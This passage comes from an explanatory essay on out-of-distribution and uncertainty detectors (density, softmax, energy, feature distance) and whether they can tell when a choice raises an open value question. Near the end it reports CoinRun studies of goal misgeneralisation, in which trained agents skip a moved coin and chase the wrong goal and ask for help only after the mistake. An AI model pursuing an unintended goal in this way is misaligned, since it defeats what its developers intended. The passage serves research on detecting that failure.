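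Density can be a poor measure of novelty even when an image is described by its pixels, which may seem more natural than such strange coordinates. Cameras and image-processing software already transform what they record, and their designers didn't choose those transformations to make density a good measure of novelty. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, almost all of an image's pixels are near-black and a few are white. The white pixels are rare but occupy such a small region of colour space that their density is as high as that of the near-black pixels. A density detector would pass the white pixels, which stand out to the eye, and flag a particular shade of dark grey.

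Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumptions explicit. For example, the ratio of two densities is the same in every coordinate system because the correction factor cancels. But to use a ratio, an engineer has to specify how the anomalies are distributed, and a detector trained only on familiar inputs was supposed to work without that information.

### Better density models and worse detection

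The ratio also explains why a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. As Li and colleagues point out, the probability that an input is out of distribution depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x), but a density model estimates only the denominator.

Their simplest example draws familiar inputs from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The density model is a third Gaussian with the same variance and an adjustable centre μ. Setting μ to 0 reproduces the familiar distribution exactly and gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Moving μ towards minus infinity makes the model fit the familiar inputs increasingly badly, but raises the AUROC towards about 0.921, the best possible value.

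The correct model does worse because it treats −2 and 2 as equally novel, although nearly all the unfamiliar inputs in this example are on the right. A model centred far to the left assigns lower density to inputs further right, so it ranks them in the ideal order. But this works only because of where the unfamiliar inputs are. If they were centred on −2, that model's AUROC would be about 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. The example shows that fitting familiar data and detecting unfamiliar data are different goals.

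Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a density built from one bell-shaped cluster per class, to the internal features of an image classifier. As they gradually replaced the measured shape of the clusters with a generic round one, the mixture became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images, even though it fitted familiar ones less and less well.

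They also trained normalising flows of various sizes on photographs of celebrities and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, detection declined as the fit improved.

A more modern generative model didn't solve the problem. The Diffusion Transformer generates images by learning to remove noise, and its error in doing so can serve as a novelty score. Li and colleagues tested one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model detected photographs of plants and animals from another dataset reasonably well, but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, even though it had never trained on the texture dataset.

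### Density methods from 2025 and 2026

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, partly defend density. If unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the space, p(x | OOD) is constant, so ranking inputs by low density gives the same order as the ideal likelihood ratio, and no detector could achieve a higher AUROC. Whether the inputs are uniform depends on the coordinates, so they suggest looking for a space where density works well.

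One detector estimated density from the internal features of an image classifier instead of from pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it separated out the house numbers with an AUROC of about 0.93, so the failure from 2018 isn't inevitable. But when the familiar data were 200 classes from ImageNet, its AUROC was only 0.52 on similar-looking unfamiliar images and 0.64 on more distant ones.

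On CIFAR-10, better density estimators were also better detectors, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' findings. But on ImageNet, a single Gaussian beat the much more sophisticated diffusion model. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed more training. The two sets of results suggest that no general rule connects a density model's quality to its success as a detector.

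Bomatter and colleagues' method, Signal in the Noise, also uses a normalising flow to convert an image into a list of numbers, but it tests whether the numbers follow a bell curve and look independent of one another, rather than using the density. This would catch the 1,000-dimensional point that passed the typicality test, since a list of 999 zeros and one huge number doesn't follow a bell curve. In their experiments, the method consistently outperformed raw density, typicality and a third method that combines several density statistics.

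They also warn that benchmark scores can overstate how well a detector works. An earlier method scored an AUROC of 0.999 at separating CIFAR-10 from celebrity photographs when researchers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones, because it was responding to the blur this introduced. When the researchers shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

Signal in the Noise also guarantees a false positive rate, which an engineer can set at, say, 5 per cent using familiar data. But a false positive here is any familiar input that the detector flags. If the families in the wedding example used such a detector, a flag on the familiar question of serving meat would count as an error, even though that is the sort of question the system should ask.

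### What a perfect density estimate would miss

Even if these technical problems were solved and a detector could measure the exact frequency of every choice, it would give no information about whether people disagree.

An AI system that advises a hospital might often receive questions about assisted dying. Because these questions are common, a perfect density detector would score them as ordinary. A typicality test would also pass them, as long as their frequency was close to average. Disagreement may make a question more common, because people discuss what they disagree about. There are many articles about whether to legalise assisted dying and few about whether to return a dropped wallet. A detector trained on data with this imbalance would score the disputed question as more familiar than the settled one.

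The frequency of a choice also depends on how finely someone divides the choices. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall and the model learns the frequency of each breed, a typical dog will seem 100 times as novel as a typical cat.

The same thing could happen with the park requests in Ashby. If a detector flags any type of request that makes up less than 2 per cent of the total, it flags only the fireworks. If the council starts recording each dog's breed, and there are 100 equally common breeds, the 39 per cent of requests about dogs split into types of 0.39 per cent each, and the detector flags them all. If the council also divides the mowing requests equally among 100 time slots, each type falls to 0.6 per cent, and the detector flags every request, even though the residents' opinions haven't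 changed.

Rewording has a similar effect. For text, the usual density score is perplexity, which measures how unlikely the words are according to a language model. "Let dogs off the lead" and "Permit the unrestrained exercise of canines" describe the same option, but the second wording is much rarer. Le Lan and Dinh note that the probability of a text also depends on its language and on how the software divides it into units.

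An engineer could try to fix this by grouping all descriptions of the same option before counting them. This would work for the dogs, but on contested questions people often disagree about which descriptions are equivalent. Some people regard assisted dying as a form of medical care, and others regard it as killing a patient. A request for it would fall in the most common category the hospital's system handles if it were grouped with requests for care, but in one of the rarest if it were grouped with requests to kill a patient. The engineer would have to take a side before the detector could compute a score.

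## Softmax confidence and energy scores

Unlike density, softmax confidence and energy come from the outputs of a classifier, so they can reflect the labels it learned from.

### From logits to scores

A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. If f_y(x) is the logit for label y, then

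p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

Softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability, is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both misclassified inputs and inputs from outside the training distribution. Inputs with low scores are flagged in both cases. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the score had an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting errors and 0.96 for detecting a mixture of unfamiliar scenes and random noise.

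The probability can still mislead when read literally. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 per cent on random noise. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them become large differences between probabilities. The score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 only because real digits usually got even higher confidence.

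Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the energy score instead. In its simplest form,

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

Large logits give low energy, and a detector flags inputs whose energy is high. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula links the two scores:

log(max probability) = energy + largest logit.

The log of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Adding the two cancels the overall level of the logits, so softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between them. If every logit rises by 5, the confidence stays the same and the energy falls by 5.

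Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph from CIFAR-10 and an unfamiliar image of a house number. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They then tested both scores on six collections of unfamiliar images. With thresholds that let 95 per cent of familiar images pass, softmax confidence let 51 per cent of unfamiliar images pass and energy let 33 per cent pass. Over all thresholds, energy's advantage was small. Its average AUROC was 0.919, compared with 0.909 for softmax confidence, and it had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on house numbers and textures.

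Liu and colleagues prefer energy partly because they think it aligns with the density of the inputs. Training raises the logit of the correct label on familiar examples, which tends to lower their energy. But the training loss, −log p(y | x), doesn't determine the energy of any input, because adding a number c(x) to all the logits for x leaves every probability unchanged. Two classifiers can therefore have the same probabilities and losses but rank inputs by energy in opposite orders. Energy measures familiarity only if the network happens to produce larger logits for familiar inputs, and even then it is as poor a guide to disagreement as density is.

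### Four pairs of logits

Suppose a robot takes over from the house-sitter. Its classifier has learned the label "keep" from family letters and the label "throw out" from old newspapers. It now examines four objects, with these invented logits:

| Object | Logits (keep, throw out) | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper with the grandmother's letter in its margins | (10, 10) | 0.50 | −10.69 |
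| An empty crisp packet | (0, 0) | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| An ordinary family letter | (10, 0) | 0.99995 | −10.00 |
| A handwritten shopping list | (2, 0) | 0.88 | −2.13 |

The newspaper and the crisp packet both get a confidence of 0.50. The classifier has strong evidence for both labels for the newspaper, but no evidence for either label for the packet. The robot should ask the owner about the newspaper but doesn't need to ask about the packet, which the owner would obviously want in the bin.

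The two objects' energy scores are ten units apart, but their order is wrong for this purpose. A threshold of −5 would flag the packet and the shopping list and pass the newspaper. The newspaper scores as slightly more ordinary than the family letter because its second large logit adds to the sum inside the logarithm. Any threshold low enough to flag the newspaper would also flag the other three objects.

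Energy depends mainly on the largest logit, f_max. With K labels, it always lies between −f_max − log K and −f_max. If there are two labels and f_max stays fixed, a rival label can lower the energy by at most log 2, or about 0.69, and this always makes the input look more ordinary.

A real network might give the newspaper smaller logits, such as (5, 5). The newspaper's energy would then be −5.69, higher than the family letter's. But an object with logits of about (5.7, 0), a clear "keep", would have the same energy, so the score still wouldn't show that the instructions conflict.

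The two scores are more informative together. When confidence is low, low energy suggests conflicting evidence, while high energy suggests little evidence of any kind. With only two labels, the scores together determine the size of both logits.

Even so, softmax confidence flags the newspaper only because its logits are equal. If newsprint influenced the classifier a little more than handwriting did, making the logits (8, 12), the confidence would be 0.98 and the robot would throw the letter out, even though the owner's two instructions would conflict as much as before.

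A classifier's confidence also doesn't show whether other rules, which it didn't learn, would fit the training data. The tank classifier had learned to detect brightness rather than tanks, so it could label a photo of a forest under cloud as empty with high confidence, even if there was a tank in it. Comparing several classifiers trained on the same data might reveal the conflict between the two rules.

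### Uncertain photographs and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, about which known label is correct, from uncertainty about whether an input is out of distribution. Detectors based on logits use the first as a stand-in for the second. Li and colleagues tested the two ways this could fail.

Li and colleagues first looked at familiar inputs with high label uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several things that have their own labels. A picture of a desk, for example, might include a keyboard and a mouse. The researchers used human annotations to select photographs with more than one valid label. The classifiers were much less certain about these than about other familiar photographs. The logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating these photographs with several valid labels from photographs of things the classifiers had never learned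 to name.

They also found many unfamiliar inputs with low label uncertainty. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. Similarly, logit-based scores from larger networks trained on ImageNet did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures.

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three collections of unfamiliar images, again with thresholds that let 95 per cent of familiar images pass. On average, softmax confidence let 66.5 per cent of the unfamiliar images through. Energy, entropy and the largest logit each let through more than 60 per cent.

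A test on language gave worse results. The language model BART had been trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96 per cent accurate on familiar examples. Li and colleagues then gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, which is based on image captions, and QNLI, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. At the 95 per cent threshold, the four scores let through 95 to 96 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 83 to 88 per cent of the QNLI pairs. A random score would have let through 95 per cent, so the detectors did no better than chance on SNLI at this threshold.

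SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so BART could be confident and correct about SNLI captions even though their source is unfamiliar. A detector's failure to flag them therefore need not mean the classifier is at fault. Confidence about dogs is a worse sign when a classifier's only labels are "car" and "truck", because neither is correct.

These errors have different implications for a system that should ask about values. A photograph with two valid labels is a little like a choice with two defensible answers, and high uncertainty is appropriate for both. The photograph counts as a false alarm only because the detector was meant to find novelty. But the dogs show that high confidence isn't evidence that a choice is settled. A classifier that has learned to approve routine requests could be equally confident about approving an unprecedented one.

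### Training a classifier to be uncertain

Engineers can try to correct overconfidence with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over all the labels when it receives an unfamiliar example. Li and colleagues found that this helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most kinds of unfamiliar image. But it didn't help with handwritten digits, and it reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar subjects.

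Outlier exposure also makes value ambiguity harder to find. If the robot's classifier learned to give unfamiliar objects a probability of 0.50 for each label, the crisp packet would by design get the same probabilities as the newspaper. The better this training worked, the weaker low confidence would be as a sign that two instructions conflict.

Liu and colleagues also trained with unfamiliar examples, but penalised low energy on them and high energy on familiar ones. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this let through 3.3 per cent of unfamiliar images, compared with 8.5 per cent for outlier exposure. Because the penalty applies to energy, the classifier doesn't have to give every class the same probability when an input is unfamiliar. The newspaper and the packet could therefore remain distinguishable, although a detector using energy alone would still let the newspaper through.

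A classifier could also have an extra label for anything outside the known classes. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier correctly gave bottles and cans the extra label, but it couldn't reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. Similarly, a classifier with a "disputed" label might not recognise a dispute about fireworks if all its examples of disputes were about dogs in parks.

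### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothes

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that softmax scores mix ambiguity with novelty. Standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so the researchers made a dataset called Dirty-MNIST by adding ambiguous digits to the usual handwritten ones. Each ambiguous digit has several plausible labels. For example, a scrawl might be a 4 or a 9. They used pictures of clothes as the unfamiliar inputs.

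The experiment measured label uncertainty with softmax entropy, −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x), which uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and log 10, or about 2.30, when ten labels share it equally. Entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be. For pictures of clothes, it ranged from low to high, and classifiers trained on the same data could give the same picture very different values.

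Mukhoti and colleagues then estimated how dense the training examples were around each input's internal features. This feature density separated the digits from the clothes, but was similar for clear and ambiguous digits. The method also required a network whose features preserved differences between inputs. In two older network designs that lacked this property, the features of clothes overlapped with those of digits.

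They recommend checking feature density first, then softmax entropy. If feature density is low, the input is unfamiliar and its softmax probabilities can't be trusted. If feature density is high, softmax entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. This ambiguity is meaningful only for inputs that the training distribution can produce, because when p(x) is zero, p(y | x) = p(x, y)/p(x) is zero divided by zero.

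This gives a novelty detector a more limited role in finding open value questions. A classifier might estimate that 55 per cent of Ashby's residents would support some new kind of request. If its training data contains no votes on similar requests, that estimate is an extrapolation, and a novelty detector could warn of this. But the detector would only be checking whether to trust an estimate of disagreement, which something else would have to produce.

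Separation was also easier in Dirty-MNIST than in many realistic cases. On a harder test with ImageNet photographs, feature density had an AUROC of only 0.59 with one standard network, and softmax entropy had 0.51.

In another of their experiments, a digit classifier started with 20 labelled examples and requested five more labels at a time from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When it chose the digits with the highest softmax entropy, a measure of label uncertainty, its test accuracy never rose much above 50 per cent. When it chose those with the lowest feature density, it reached 70 per cent with 240 labels. Choosing by entropy used up its requests on ambiguous digits, where another label did little to improve accuracy.

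A system that asks about values should detect when people are evenly divided, even if those cases reveal little about easier ones.

### Labels that preserve disagreement

Label uncertainty is closer than novelty to what an ambiguity detector should measure, but only if the labels record disagreement, as the individual votes in Ashby did.

Suppose 55 per cent of residents would allow a concert in the park and 45 per cent would refuse it. If the training data include each vote separately, and the classifier's probability for "allow" is q, the average loss on this request is

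−0.55 log q − 0.45 log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is −0.55/q + 0.45/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.55. A classifier that fits the votes perfectly therefore reproduces the split, with a softmax confidence of only 0.55. Its two logits differ by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

If the training data contain only the majority verdict, the label is always "allow" and the loss is −log q. The loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the logits further apart. The model then becomes as confident about the concert as about mowing the football pitch. A detector that flags confidence below 0.70 would catch the concert in the first case but not in the second.

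Majority labels may retain some of the disagreement if they come from small panels. Suppose the same request appears many times in the training data and a different random panel votes on it each time. The proportion of panels that allow the concert, which is also the best value of q, grows with the size of the panel:

| Residents on each panel | Proportion of majority verdicts that allow the concert |
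|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 0.84 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 |

Large panels give a more reliable verdict but remove the evidence of disagreement. An engineer who wants both can keep the individual votes and compute the majority separately.

Even with individual votes as labels, label uncertainty is an imperfect measure of disagreement, because details missing from the input also raise it. Suppose all residents agree that dogs may run free in the meadow but not in the playground, and 55 per cent of requests concern the meadow. If the form doesn't say where the dog will be, the best possible classifier gives "allow" a probability of 0.55, even though asking for the location would settle every case.

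Votes also don't cover underdetermined choices that nobody has judged. The robot's classifier was uncertain about the newspaper because two sets of past examples supported different answers equally well, and nobody had voted on the newspaper.

### The answer probabilities of language models

A language model also applies softmax to the logits for the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter is its softmax confidence. Some AI agents ask for help when the probabilities of their possible actions indicate uncertainty.

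The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers with a probability of 0.70 should be correct. A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers well. If it always gave 0.90 to its correct answers and 0.80 to its wrong ones, its probabilities would separate the two groups perfectly.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested both properties in 14 language models fine-tuned for chat, using five sets of multiple-choice questions and two wordings of the instructions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily have been due to chance.

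The ranking was more useful, and it improved with the model's accuracy. The least accurate model's probabilities separated its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with about 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the trend suggests that better models could rank their answers more reliably without becoming better calibrated.

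Even miscalibrated probabilities can help a system decide when not to answer. Plaut and colleagues gave each model one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and minus two for a wrong answer. They used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which the model would abstain. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chat damages calibration and distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. They rely partly on an earlier study by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models were well calibrated before fine-tuning. Plaut and colleagues tested only the fine-tuned versions of their 14 models, so their own experiments don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

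The arithmetic of the concert vote suggests one way in which post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning for chat, could hide disagreement about values. Pretraining on text uses the same kind of loss as training on individual votes. If 55 per cent of the answers to some question in the training text are "yes", the best prediction is 0.55. Now suppose post-training rewards the model with one point whenever a randomly chosen person prefers its answer, and 55 per cent of people prefer "yes". If the model says "yes" with probability q, its expected reward is

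0.55q + 0.45(1 − q) = 0.45 + 0.10q.

This is highest when q = 1, so training towards the reward favours a model that always outputs "yes", even though the calculation included every individual preference. In practice, developers often penalise large departures from the pretrained model, which weakens the effect. Plaut and colleagues didn't test this simplified example.

Their questions also have exactly one official answer each, so the results don't show how the models' confidence behaves on moral dilemmas. In one question from WinoGrande, the dataset with the weakest ranking (an average AUROC of only 0.58), Neil tells Craig that "he" has to look after a child today because someone did it last time, and the model must say who did it last time. Plaut and colleagues note that some people could find it unclear whether Neil is taking on the job or assigning it. Low confidence would be reasonable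 whichever name the answer key contains.

Plaut and colleagues point out that, outside multiple-choice tests, a low probability could mean either that several answers are correct or that none is good. If a model's top answer has a probability of 0.50, the question might have two defensible answers, or it might be so garbled that no answer fits. A system would need to consult people if the question has two defensible answers, but ask the user to rephrase it if it is garbled.

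## Feature-distance detectors

A feature-distance detector uses the network's internal representation of the input, which the classifier computes one step before the final numbers that a logit-based detector uses.

### Internal features

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the last layer's output is the logits. Engineers usually call the numbers that enter the last layer the input's features. If z is the list of features, the logits are Wz + b, where W and b are weights set by training.

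Features are often a better guide to similarity than pixels. If someone moves a camera slightly between two photographs of the same cat, nearly every pixel changes, but a well-trained network gives the two photographs similar features. Features also contain more information than logits. A classifier with two labels has only two logits but may have hundreds of features, so inputs with very different features can have the same logits. Identical features always produce identical logits, so, as Li and colleagues point out, logit-based detectors also fail when unfamiliar inputs have the same features as familiar ones.

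### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a point is from the centre of a group. Lee and colleagues proposed it for OOD detection in 2018. An engineer runs the training examples through the network and averages the features of each class c to find its centre, μ_c. The engineer also computes a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class centres and which of them vary together. The novelty score of an input with features z is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

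s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ puts the features on a common scale. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and varies independently of the others, a difference of 3 units from the centre on that feature adds 9 to an input's score. If the standard deviation is 3, the same difference adds only 1.

The score is closely related to density. If each class has a bell-shaped cluster of features with covariance Σ, the log density of a class at z is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from its centre. This distance is less sensitive than density to how the inputs are described, since stretching or rotating the feature space leaves it unchanged. But a nonlinear change, such as taking the logarithm of a feature, can still change which inputs look novel. Researchers have also used the distance to monitor conversations with language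 models, for example in a project from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

A single bell-shaped cluster can describe a class poorly. Suppose the "acceptable" class contains two very different kinds of request, each with its own cluster of features. The class centre then lies in the empty space between the clusters, and an input at the centre gets the lowest possible score even though no training example resembles it.

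Sun and colleagues avoided this assumption in 2022 by using the distance to nearby training examples. In its simplest form, the detector stores the features of every training example and scores a new input by its distance from the k-th nearest one. An input in the empty space between the clusters would get a high score. Choosing k greater than 1 prevents a single odd training example from giving every input near it a low score.

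### Two points at the same distance

Suppose a network has learned to sort requests into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and has only two features. The acceptable requests are centred at (−3, 0) and the unacceptable ones at (3, 0). Both classes are equally common, and each feature independently has a variance of 1 around its class centre, so the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance. Here are two new requests:

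| Features of the request | Squared distance from "acceptable" | Squared distance from "unacceptable" | Novelty score | Probability of "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| (3, 3) | 45 | 9 | 9 | more than 0.9999999 |

The first request is equally likely to belong to either class. The second is almost certainly unacceptable, with odds of e^((45 − 9)/2) = e¹⁸, or about 66 million to one. If the second feature records the sum of money involved, this could be a request to help steal a very large amount, which is unusual but clearly wrong.

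Both requests have a novelty score of 9, so no threshold separates them. The detector would flag both at a threshold of about 6, which would let 95 per cent of familiar requests pass, and neither at a threshold of 10.

The two distances are enough to separate the requests, since they are equal for the first and differ by 36 for the second, but the score uses only the smaller distance. An engineer could use the difference instead. However, in this example, half the difference equals the gap between the logits of the best possible classifier, so the new score would measure label uncertainty again.

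The detector flags the even split only because the classes are far apart. If their centres were at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the request at (0, 0) would still be an even split but would score only 1, below the average of about 1.7 for familiar requests. Close calls, with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 of being unacceptable, would also make up about a fifth of requests, compared with about 0.1 per cent when the centres are at −3 and 3. A distance detector therefore tends to flag close calls only when they are rare. This fits the earlier experiment with ambiguous digits, where the training data contained many such digits and feature density barely distinguished them from clear ones.

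Nearest-neighbour distance makes a slightly different error. With the centres back at −3 and 3, on average twice as many training examples lie within any short distance of (0, 0) as of (3, 3), because both classes contribute. The k-th nearest example is therefore usually closer for the doubtful request at (0, 0) than for the clear one at (3, 3), so the detector scores the doubtful request as more ordinary. Energy had the same fault, since a second large logit made the grandmother's newspaper look more familiar.

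### Dogs with the features of cats

In the two-feature example, the network at least had features that distinguished the requests. Li and colleagues tested what happens when a network lacks the features a detector needs. They trained a network to tell apart CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showed it photographs of dogs.

The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, which is barely better than guessing. A network can distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur, legs and ears, which dogs also have, so this one did not need to learn the finer details that separate cats from dogs.

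To measure how common this problem is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of each of four ImageNet networks to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They call this classifier an oracle. Ordinary detectors are built without examples of the unfamiliar images, so the oracle's performance is an estimate of the best that any feature-based detector could do. Even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones.

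Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. This is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, which can only separate two groups with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might do better. But a detector that has never seen an unfamiliar image is unlikely to find a complicated boundary that the oracle missed. The error fell slowly as networks got larger. The largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5 per cent on unfamiliar images similar to those in ImageNet.

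An engineer could run a similar test for value ambiguity by training an oracle on the features of choices that people have labeled open or settled. If the oracle failed, a distance detector using the same features would probably fail too. If it succeeded, the engineer could use the oracle instead of the distance detector.

### Too many irrelevant features

A distance detector can also fail when the network has the right features, because differences in irrelevant features can hide the ones that matter.

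Suppose unfamiliar requests are centred at (3, 3) in the earlier example and vary as much as familiar ones do. Their second feature is 3 units higher than usual, and the Mahalanobis distance detects them with an AUROC of about 0.95. Now add 98 irrelevant features, each varying independently with variance 1 in both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A familiar request's squared distance from its class centre then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The change in the second feature still adds only 9 on average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.67.

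Li and colleagues found this problem in all four ImageNet networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the combined features of familiar and unfamiliar images. They kept only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two transformer networks, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

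But the selection used the unfamiliar images that the detector was supposed to find, and it didn't transfer well to other kinds of images. In one network, the 32 directions that helped detect objects similar to those in ImageNet made it significantly harder to detect textures, plants and animals. Two more advanced methods try to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only familiar data, but in the transformer networks these methods gave negligible improvements or made detection worse.

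Combining features with logits wasn't dependable either. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence on the same scale and added them. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on the other two sets of unfamiliar images.

For a system that should ask about values, the relevant features also depend on what people want, as they did for the paragliding organisers.

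### The moved coin

CoinRun, the video game from Plaut's experiment, is closer to the problem of value ambiguity than photographs of dogs, which raise no question about values. An agent starts at the left end of a computer-generated level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In standard levels the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so either the coin or the wall could be the goal.

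In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the standard levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they tended to miss the coin and continue to the right-hand end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

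Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they made training more varied by placing the coin randomly in more of the levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that a small change was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. But a developer would make that change only after noticing that the coin's position was ambiguous.

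### Asking for help at the wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined whether an agent could detect the problem itself and ask for help. They trained one agent on standard levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. At each time step in a test, the first agent either chose its own action or asked the mentor to choose for that step. The researchers ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and compared the average rewards of methods that asked equally often.

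The first five scores used the agent's probabilities and logits for its possible actions. Two were softmax confidence and the largest logit. Two more were the probability and logit of the action the agent actually chose, which wasn't always the most likely one. The fifth was entropy. The thresholds came from the scores on the training levels. For example, one threshold would have made the agent ask on 20 per cent of the training steps.

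On the test levels, that threshold made the agent ask on very close to 20 per cent of steps, and the other thresholds gave similar results. The agent would have asked more often than in training if it had generally been less certain when the coin moved, so these scores gave almost no overall sign that the levels had changed.

The agent still earned more with each of the five methods than it did without help, and the methods did not differ significantly. But it usually asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

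Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asked there because it had found no coin and the level hadn't ended. In the training levels, an agent that reached the far right collected the coin and finished, so standing at the wall while the game continued was unfamiliar. On this explanation, the scores responded to the novelty that followed the agent's mistake. A system that asked about values in the same way might ask only after doing something irreversible, such as shredding the grandmother's letter.

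#### An anomaly detector and a random rule

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a neural network to map ordinary inputs into the smallest possible sphere. It scores novelty by distance from the sphere's centre, which makes it a feature-distance detector. One version used the image on the screen, and the other used the agent's features from the layer just before its output.

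The version that used the image barely improved on the five earlier scores, possibly because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The version that used the agent's features did better, but it was only about as good as a rule that ignored the game and asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. The random rule significantly outperformed the five scores based on the agent's actions.

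Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions worked well because many of them came early in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin. The feature-based detector also triggered questions throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these questions and the appearance of a coin in the middle. The agent's reward with this detector therefore seems to have come from asking early rather than from detecting the change.

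#### Two helpers trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper decided whether to use the first agent's action or the mentor's. One helper received the screen image and the other received the first agent's features. Developers of a real system couldn't use this approach because they wouldn't have the test levels in advance.

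Both helpers did far better than every earlier method, but they asked at different times:

| What the helper received | Share of steps on which it asked when the coin was present | Share when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image on the screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The first agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the image consistently asked when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper with the agent's features asked less than half as often when a coin was present as when it was absent. It usually asked near ledges, where the first agent might need help deciding whether to jump. Many of the coins in the helper's training levels were on ledges, so the helper earned high rewards this way without any information about where the coin was.

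Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's features probably don't represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since the features might contain information about the coin that the helper ignored because asking near ledges worked well enough. A more direct test would be an oracle like the one Li and colleagues used, a classifier trained to tell from the agent's features whether a coin is on the screen. If it did no better than guessing, the evidence for their conclusion would be much stronger.

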